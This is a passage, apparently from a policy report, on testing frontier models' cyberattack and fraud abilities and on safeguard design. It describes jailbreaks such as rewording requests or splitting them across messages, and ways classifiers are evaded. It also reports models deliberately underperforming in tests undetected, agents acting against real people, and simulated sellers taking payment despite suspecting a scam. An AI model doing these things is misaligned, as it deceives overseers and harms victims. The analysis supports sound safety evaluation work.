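| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% | Irregular, September 2026 |
| Zero Energy: taking over a hardened simulated network | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | AISI, December 2026 |

Evasion barely changed while everything else rose. An alert security team may therefore still be a serious obstacle to an attacker who uses Astra, but the network simulations did not include one.

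### How a test can understate ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out, a problem called under-elicitation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend that when the concern is a sophisticated attacker, testers keep improving the instructions, the tools and even the model's training until further effort yields little. They concede that a hostile state might still get more out of the model, for instance by training it on a private collection of software flaws.

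A test can greatly understate what a model can do if it gives the model weak tools or a small token budget. A model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and keep track of a long task. To compare models over several years, AISI uses a simple scaffold and stops each narrow task after 2.5 million tokens, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its trend in the length of task that models can reliably complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

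Containment can lower scores too. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used that access to act against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes much tighter controls. OpenAI likewise ran ExploitGym offline. These precautions are sensible, but criminals will not work under the same restrictions, and some attacks may be easier with a live connection.

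Most of these tests also measure the model working alone, whereas a skilled criminal could correct its mistakes and supply knowledge it lacks. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human intruder on Zero Energy. Testing a claim about attackers with undergraduate training therefore requires a different experiment, in which people with that training attempt the work with and without the model. Goemans and colleagues think such trials are valuable but expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers do not have a criminal's motives.

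Finally, a model may deliberately underperform in tests. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. In September 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when pushed to. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed such behaviour in safety research.

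These problems make a low score harder to trust, which matters to any developer that wants to use one as evidence of safety. They don't cast doubt on a high score, because a model that broke into a browser has shown that it can do so.

### The inability argument

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous, even with no safeguards at all. Goemans and colleagues set out this inability argument step by step:

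1. The developer divides cyber risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with a technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios that would still cause unacceptable harm. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones.
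3. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are feasible to test and should predict success in the real thing. Here these are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The pass marks come from how well people at different levels of skill perform.
4. The developer runs the tests. If the model does not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

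The argument is that a model that could help with the attack would do well on the puzzles, and this model does badly, so it cannot help. This assumes that the puzzles predict real attacks, which is the argument's weak point. Goemans and colleagues list several ways the assumption could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its model is bad at. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the scenarios may miss them. Several modest skills might also combine to make a model more capable than its separate scores indicate. Developers cannot test for entirely new kinds of attack, so there the argument relies on monitoring after release and a readiness to withdraw the model, which developers have strong commercial reasons not to do.

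Leaving defenders out of a test does not weaken this argument, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is even less likely to take over a defended one. Crude tests were therefore good enough while models failed them. AISI recalls that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. But AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warned that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger level, because small doubts about the tests then matter much more.

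Developers can no longer argue that their strongest models are unable to help with harmful cyberattacks. To make that argument for Astra, OpenAI would have to show that the model cannot help with even the easiest harmful attacks, but it has seen Astra carry out far harder ones. Astra left seven Elite challenges unsolved, but these are among the hardest targets anyone has set, so those failures don't show that it would fail at easier attacks. OpenAI must argue instead that its safeguards prevent attackers from using Astra's abilities.

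Developers still reason in a similar way about smaller models. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable in cyber work than Claude Mythos 5 and gave it safeguards like those on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are more capable than Sonnet 5. This is a reasonable way to decide which models need the strictest safeguards, but it is weaker than a true inability argument. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of AISI's expert-level tasks in spring 2026, so a model somewhat below it might still help a novice a great deal. To show inability, Anthropic would have to compare Sonnet 5 with what a novice can do unaided, rather than with Mythos 5.

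The argument works better when the harm is hard to carry out and the developer defines it narrowly. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the most capable cyber model available for download, on a 32-step intrusion called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. Its developer could fairly claim that the model was unlikely to complete such an intrusion by itself, but not that it was useless to a criminal stuck on one step. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill to continue or because it could not keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, a human attacker could supply the plan.

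## Testing what the model could do in a fraud

Testers can use a computer to check whether a model has broken into a network, but they can learn whether a scam message works only from how people respond to it. The text alone reveals little. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" instead got past most of those refusals. One of the resulting messages invited the reader to join a research project, and a real research coordinator could have sent the same words. Grading the text would also miss most of the harm, which depends more on how many victims one criminal can handle with the model than on how well it writes.

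### Phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, into four groups and sent them phishing emails. The first group received a lightly adapted piece of ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link. The second received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool working without human help searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed a personal email, and again 54% clicked. For the fourth group, a person could correct the tool's work, but the click rate was almost the same, at 56%.

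The gap between the spam and the other emails is large enough to be convincing. The tie between the experts and the AI is much less certain, because each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a measured 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each email to its reader. Doing the tool's work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, whereas the tool cost about four cents per email. The study is therefore better evidence that AI makes tailored phishing cheap than that AI writes as persuasively as an expert.

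Students may respond quite differently from the older people whom many scammers target. In 2025 two of the same researchers worked with journalists on a test that Reuters reported in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. The reporters got popular chatbots to write phishing emails and to advise on the best time of day to send them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that they sent 268 chatbot-written emails in this test to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11% per volunteer but only 4.5% per email. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the emails, an offer of free coffee, even after being told that the goal was to "scam users for money".

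This test shows that chatbot-written phishing works on some older people. It can't show uplift, because nobody received an email written by a person for comparison. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails written by Meta's model, but the emails followed different templates, so the study doesn't reliably show which model writes the best phishing.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much personal detail helps phishing emails persuade people. In the survey, 180 working Americans judged emails that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The simplest emails mentioned only the person's workplace. Three further levels added the person's name and job title, then their duties, then a named coworker and a shared project. Each added level raised the average rating of how convincing the emails were by about 2.4 points out of 100, and raised the odds that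 a participant would choose to open the link by 28%. Over all three added levels, the odds roughly double (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so a criminal with poor information might do better with a plainer email.

The participants knew that every email was fake, and they only said what they would do. The survey is useful for comparing emails, but it can't predict how many people would click in a busy inbox.

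### Romance scams

A phishing email can work if the victim is careless once, but an investment scam can take weeks of friendly conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them low-level workers. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats. The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building.

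For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

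A difference of six people is weak evidence that AI is better at this than humans. The partners also recommended different apps (the human a puzzle app, the AI a productivity app), so part of the gap may come from the apps. Real scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas, so they may well be more persuasive than university staff. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, the study can't show whether an AI would keep a stranger interested.

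The more solid result is that a model now well out of date passed as human for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided their partner was real. One asked the AI directly and accepted its story that it was typing between work projects.

### Donations as a stand-in for theft

Installing an app costs nothing, so it may not show how people behave when they have to give up money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

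This is a strong design, with random assignment, a large sample and skilled human competitors. Related experiments by the same team suggest that the AI won because it could write more, and faster. In debates about public policy, its advantage over coached champion debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its false claims also persuaded people about as well as its true ones, which is worrying because a scammer has no reason to stick to the truth.

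Even so, persuading someone to donate is only a partial proxy for defrauding them. In both cases a stranger talks someone into giving up money, but the donors were giving a small bonus to a famous charity and had nothing to fear if the appeal was exaggerated. A fraud victim has to trust an unknown company or person and may hand over years of savings, sometimes after a bank or a relative has objected. It is hard to know whether an AI that persuades people to donate an extra 15 pence would have a similar advantage when thousands of pounds are at stake.

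The fundraisers also had a handicap that real scammers don't, because the experiment blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they pasted scripted replies. The AI's lead over real scammers might therefore be smaller than its lead over the fundraisers.

About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This offers little reassurance about scams that need only one payment. It matters more for frauds that take money repeatedly, although a scammer would normally keep talking to the victim between payments.

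### Whether models refuse to take part

These experiments measured what happens once a model is helping. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get that help with the safeguards on. The simplest ones count refusals. Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models from 2025. Some requests were blunt, some were presented as academic research, some left out the criminal purpose and some included a claim that the safety filters were off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one approach.

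Some of these failures are debatable. One request was for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly, and a real grandchild might need to send one. A model that refused every such request would turn away many honest users.

Criminals can also spread a request over several messages. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested this at AISI with 14 models. The crimes were romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive, and each conversation had 12 prompts that followed one of them from planning to expansion. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale, after the researchers had compared its grades with those of human experts. In 88.5% of cases the tested model refused or gave only generic material. In 5.6% of cases the answer contained something ready to use,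 but the figure was 22.5% for two models with their safety training removed. Requests that sounded innocent got more help than openly criminal ones.

Mai and colleagues concluded that the information models provided gave fraudsters relatively little uplift. This is fairly reassuring about novices who need instructions. However, the prompts were fixed, so the testers couldn't build on a promising answer as a criminal would, and they used only simple jailbreaks. An organised gang also already has playbooks and mostly wants a model for labour.

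*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether models would supply that labour. Ten recent models played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In this common scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%.

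Counting refusals would have hidden a large difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. Opus refused or warned the buyer in only seven of its 120 conversations, and GPT never did. But Opus took an advance payment in only 25 conversations, compared with 90 for GPT, because Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money.

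The 61% doesn't estimate how many real people would pay, because Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable and told them that they were in a simulation. The same model also played both buyer and seller, so a model that is gullible as a buyer looks more skilful as a seller. Taking the fee doesn't prove that a model was willing to commit fraud either, because the model wasn't told that the furniture wouldn't arrive. An honest seller might give similar instructions, though few would discourage buyers from collecting the furniture themselves.

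Some of the sellers' behaviour is harder to excuse. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the most cautious buyer, who then paid every time. Among the models whose reasoning Squire could read, the seller recognised a possible scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no furniture to deliver, but it justified one of these sales in its reasoning with "I do intend to deliver".

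Developers run tests of this kind too. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, as Squire describes it, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. This measures persuasive ability, while Squire's test measures willingness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model handles requests to commit fraud as an agent more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The overview gives no figure, so a bank or regulator can't tell from it how often Astra still helps with fraud.

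Filters that check individual messages have the same difficulty with friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran three of them on 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues that stopped before any demand for money. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught none of the romance scams, though it caught 97.6% of the tax scams in a parallel test. The tools from OpenAI and Google, which look mainly for abusive language, also caught none. A filter would have to check the whole conversation, and even then it might find nothing suspicious if the gang asked for the money elsewhere.

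### Voice cloning

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that combines a language model with artificial speech to make scam calls automatically. In controlled experiments, ViKing obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. The experiments measured whether the calls worked, not whether listeners thought the voice was real. They are also weak evidence about distress scams, which depend on a clone of a specific relative's voice.

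Consumer Reports' 2025 review, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of six products lacked basic protections against cloning a voice without permission. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing an existing recording from a computer.

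Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, which NBC Miami reports was difficult to fake without another cloning service. That is a serious weakness because other services ask only for a ticked box. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered the ticked box easy to bypass. A criminal can therefore get around one company's consent check by using a service with a weaker one.

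The review describes the products as they were in early 2025, and the companies may have changed their checks since. A company that wants to rely on its consent check today should commission a new test and let the testers use rival products to try to defeat the check.

### What AI does to the cost of a scam

Suppose a gang can spend $10,000 a month on conversations with possible victims (all figures here are invented). Each conversation costs $50 of a worker's time, so the gang can afford 200. If 2% of people reply to its first message, it has to contact 10,000 people to start those conversations. One in twenty of those who reply eventually pays, losing $2,000 on average.

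The gang then starts using a model. A conversation now costs $2, including the model's fees and the wages of a worker who supervises it. Better opening messages also raise the reply rate to 2.5%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and AI cost per conversation | $50 | $2 | 25 times lower |
| Conversations for $10,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 25 times higher |
| Reply rate | 2% | 2.5% | 1.25 times higher |
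| People contacted | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 times higher |
| Victims | 10 | 250 | 25 times higher |
| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 | None |
| Total losses | $20,000 | $500,000 | 25 times higher |

Labour cost changes most, and it accounts for all the extra victims. If AI had improved only the reply rate, the gang could still have afforded only 200 conversations and would still have had ten victims, but it would have contacted 8,000 people to find them instead of 10,000. Experiments that count clicks therefore measure something close to the reply rate, which matters least in this kind of scam. Clicks matter more when a phishing email can steal a password without any conversation.

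The gang may run into other limits before it reaches 250 victims. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over to extract the money. If those staff can handle only 50 victims a month, total losses cannot exceed $100,000, which is five times the original figure rather than 25 times.

There is little evidence about real costs. Squire paid about $18 to simulate both the buyer and the seller in all 1,200 conversations, or 2.5 cents per successful payment. But a typical successful sale took only three turns, whereas a romance scam can last for months. In interviews up to 2025, insiders named cost as the main barrier to full automation because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model, though cheaper models may since have changed that.

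Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. An increase is plausible, but its size is largely a guess because it depends on how many clicks lead to a payment, and the researchers found no credible figure for that. They instead used rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. A criminal would recover the cost of building the AI tool after targeting 2,859 people at the highest rate and 54,123 at the lowest.

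None of these experiments measured how many more conversations one worker can manage with a model than with the best free tools, which is needed to test the claim about a scam worker.

### What researchers may do to people

Ethics boards normally expect volunteers to consent, to learn the truth afterwards and to suffer no real loss, and each of these protections makes a test less like a real fraud.

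People who expect phishing will look out for it, so researchers often disclose only part of the plan. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails but didn't mention that they would track clicks. They explained everything at the end. The older volunteers in the 2025 test had agreed to a study about emails, and those who clicked immediately saw a page that explained what had happened. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers were probably more cautious than usual, which would make 11% an underestimate. In the romance study, the compulsory daily chats probably had the opposite effect, so no single correction would make all these results realistic.

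Gressel and colleagues deceived their volunteers for longer and so had to protect them more. They screened out people in severe distress, checked the chats twice a day, kept the relationships platonic and let volunteers delete their data afterwards. These precautions were sensible, but because scammers deliberately look for lonely people, the screening may have excluded some of those most at risk.

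Consent is even harder to arrange when a scam involves other people. Francia and colleagues chose an open survey partly because real emails about coworkers and shared projects could have put those coworkers and their employers at risk. The survey avoided that risk, but the researchers learned only what people said they would do.

Because researchers aren't allowed to cause real losses, they have to use a click, an app or part of a small bonus as a substitute for stolen savings. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Francia and colleagues mention a field experiment in which Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to around 7,700 people, but it also measured clicks.

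Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than its raw success rates, if both groups face the same artificial conditions. A developer can therefore learn more from a trial that compares its model with human scammers' scripts and existing tools than from a single click rate. Simulated victims can be used for some tests that would harm real people, but the developer first has to check, on small and harmless requests, that they respond roughly as people do.

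## Choosing safeguards and measuring their cost to legitimate users

Models can now write working exploits and keep up a friendly conversation for a week, so developers depend on safeguards to keep criminals from using these abilities for cyberattacks and fraud. Safeguards that stop more criminals usually stop more honest users too, so a developer has to measure both effects to decide how strict to be.

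### The layers around a hosted model

A developer controls the computers that run its hosted model, so it can check incoming requests and outgoing answers. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic does it with Claude Fable. Fable is the version of Anthropic's strongest model that anyone can buy, while vetted organisations can get the same model with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this among five current practices, but defenders need much of the knowledge it removes.

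Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is enough to stop a criminal who simply asks for ransomware. OpenAI also trained Astra on simulated tasks based on real use, to teach it to act safely as well as answer safely. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), such training changes a model's behaviour without removing its abilities, so a cleverly worded request can still bring them out. When OpenAI tested Astra without its other safeguards on prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models, it refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, but about one in twelve still worked.

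Classifiers that read requests and answers are meant to catch what the model should have refused. A jailbreak that works on the main model may fail against a separate model that only judges the exchange. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a message concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model determines which category of harm, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks it if the risk is high. These classifiers add cost and delay, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that criminals can get past them by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps.

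Other classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These can reveal a harmful task even when the wording looks innocent. If Astra's activations suggest that it is about to produce something harmful, OpenAI pauses the answer and runs a second check to determine whether to block it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a simple activation classifier called a probe screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a language model, which uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block it. Probes are fast and need little computing power, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model, and they may miss unfamiliar kinds of attack.

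When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Because the classifiers fired throughout the cyber tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. This limits the harm, but only from requests that the classifiers catch, and Opus 4.8 is itself a capable model.

Some requests are suspicious only because of who sends them. OpenAI therefore trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under these limits, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. The stricter limits do little to stop a criminal who opens a new account, and they can penalise a researcher whose honest work looks suspicious.

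Checks across several conversations are meant to catch criminals who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI lets its monitors see more context for high-risk users. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Its business customers have to accept this loss of privacy. A criminal who spreads these requests over accounts the developer cannot link may still escape notice.

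Several layers of safeguards give much better protection than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one harmful request in 10 and a classifier misses one in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail on one request in 200. But if every harmful request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, both fail on one in 20, and refusal training adds no protection beyond the classifier's. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

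### Drawing the line for cyber requests

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
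| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk activities are harder to handle because security professionals do them every day too. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network with the client's permission, but the tester's request may look identical to a criminal's. A classifier can detect the activity but not the permission, so Anthropic blocks both requests.

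Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a slight misjudgment by the classifier is more likely to block harmless work than to let an attack through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

OpenAI sets similar limits. For users outside its trusted access scheme, it blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together.

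The line between allowed and blocked requests also moves as other models improve. By December, a free model may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June, and by Anthropic's reasoning Fable should then help defenders with it. Fable 5.1, released in September, already lets every user search source code for flaws. A fall in blocked requests between two versions may therefore reflect a change in policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

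### Why fraud is harder to classify

Anthropic's prohibited category includes emails that carry malware, but these classifiers don't cover fraud that has no malware or other cyber element. They therefore exclude an email that asks an accounts department to pay into a supplier's "new" bank account, which is typical of business email compromise, one of the costliest kinds of fraud. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics, but doesn't specify which.

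Ransomware is harmful whoever asks for it, but whether an emailed payment request is fraudulent depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks. A classifier cannot check these facts by reading the email.

A developer can still prohibit some conduct outright, such as posing as a named bank or inventing profits on a fake trading platform. Other conduct is easier to judge from the pattern of use than from any single message. An account that runs sixty affectionate conversations under different names deserves attention even if each message is innocent. But a company that provides companion chatbots might show a similar pattern, so the developer would need to know something about the customer before acting.

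### Consent checks and marked audio

Unlike the developer of a general chatbot, a voice-cloning company can check whether the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. Most of the products in Consumer Reports' 2025 review did this badly.

For a stronger check, the company can have the speaker read a new, random sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample. An old recording will not contain the sentence, although another cloning tool could still fake the reading. The check also blocks honest users who have lost their voice to illness and want to recreate it from old recordings, so the company needs another way to verify them.

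Companies can also mark synthetic audio with a signal that people cannot hear but software can detect. The mark can help investigators trace a recording to a product, and a bank could scan incoming calls for it. It does not help people whose phones do not scan for it. Noise and call compression may damage the mark, and criminals can choose a tool that adds none, so a call without a mark could still be fake.

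A company that presents marking AI-generated voices as protection against fraud should test it on recordings of real telephone calls. It should report how many marked calls the detector finds, how many real voices it wrongly flags, and which banks or telephone networks use the detector.

### Why most alarms are false when misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if nearly all users are honest. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones.

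| | 1% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Good requests flagged | About 100,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 16% |

If a safeguard wrongly flags 1% of honest users, a developer that bans every flagged user could ban about 100 honest people for each criminal. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would lower that to about five, but most flags would still be wrong. A flag can therefore justify a mild response, such as an answer from a weaker model, but it is a poor reason for a ban.

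These numbers also show why OpenAI and Anthropic check in two steps. Suppose the first classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and a slower one checks only the roughly 101,000 requests the first flags. If the slower one confirms 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly confirms 5% of the legitimate ones, about 900 malicious and 5,000 legitimate requests remain flagged. About 15% of the final flags are then correct, and the developer has run the slower check on only 1% of its traffic. However, the two steps together catch 90% of the malicious requests instead of 95%.

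A classifier's overall false alarm rate can be low even when the rate for one group of users is high. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 5,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.05%. If security professionals sent 20,000 of the 10 million requests and all the false alarms fell on them, the classifier would wrongly block a quarter of their requests.

### What defenders report and how developers reply

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, so the share of all sessions with a false refusal must also be below 5%. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook it for a false-positive rate of about 5%. The average includes people who never ask about security, so false refusals could be far more common for defenders.

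Defenders say that safeguards block legitimate security work. The same practitioner saw many more legitimate security prompts blocked in testing, often because they contained ordinary terms such as "CVEs". SC Media reported similar complaints from security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force. These anecdotes do not show how often this happens.

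However, Anthropic's own help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, supports them by telling users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything about hacking. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which do not include cybersecurity.

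Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements. In August the company adjusted its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer benign requests. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although the newer model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

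Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration, so the classifier disrupted honest programmers' work to withhold help that criminals could easily get elsewhere.

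Anthropic now gives some defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot tell the model to write an exploit. The product suits a company that wants to repair its own software, but not a penetration tester who needs to try an attack.

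Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it intended in the long run, and that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Astra's system card measures part of the effect on legitimate users. In its default form, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With the trusted access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the rates were 7.4% by default and 76.9% with trusted access. The default version is therefore almost useless for this work, and OpenAI mostly intended it to be.

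Developers and users can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Anthropic counts any blocked benign prompt as a false positive when explaining its safety margin, but its Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin is a false positive under the first definition but arguably not under the second, though the user whose work was blocked would consider it a false refusal in both cases.

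### Which figures belong together

A classifier's catch rate means little without its false refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would also block all misuse. OpenAI's system card gives both rates for biology, from tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. With both rates, readers can judge whether the extra protection was worth the additional wrong refusals.

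For cyber misuse, a developer should publish these figures together, for the same version, settings and dates:

- the share of harmful test requests that the whole system stops, and the share that the model refuses by itself
- the share of legitimate requests that the system blocks, with separate figures for security professionals, programmers and everyone else
- how many of those blocks were deliberate and how many were errors
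- the share of flags in real traffic that reviewers judge to be right, with the size of the sample they checked
- the model's performance on defensive work with safeguards on and off, including any answers from a fallback model.

Comparing scores with and without safeguards matters outside security too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A score measured without safeguards therefore doesn't show how well the product the public can buy performs.

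The developer should also say whether it measures false refusals per request, per session or per user. If each request has an independent 1% chance of a false refusal, a session of 50 requests has about a 39% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

For fraud, the harmful examples should be whole conversations. The legitimate examples should come from people whose honest messages most resemble scams, such as debt collectors, charity fundraisers and relatives who urgently need money. If the legitimate examples were only requests about recipes and homework, a classifier would appear to have almost no false refusals.

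## Checking users before giving them wider access

Because attackers and defenders can send identical requests, some developers also consider who is asking. Under a trusted access scheme, the developer checks who its users are and what work they do, then relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. The developer's assurance against misuse then depends less on the safeguards and more on the checks.

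OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much answers can differ by level of access. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in common web software, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit but still declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built a tool to do so, although nothing in the request showed that the user owned the website.

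### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

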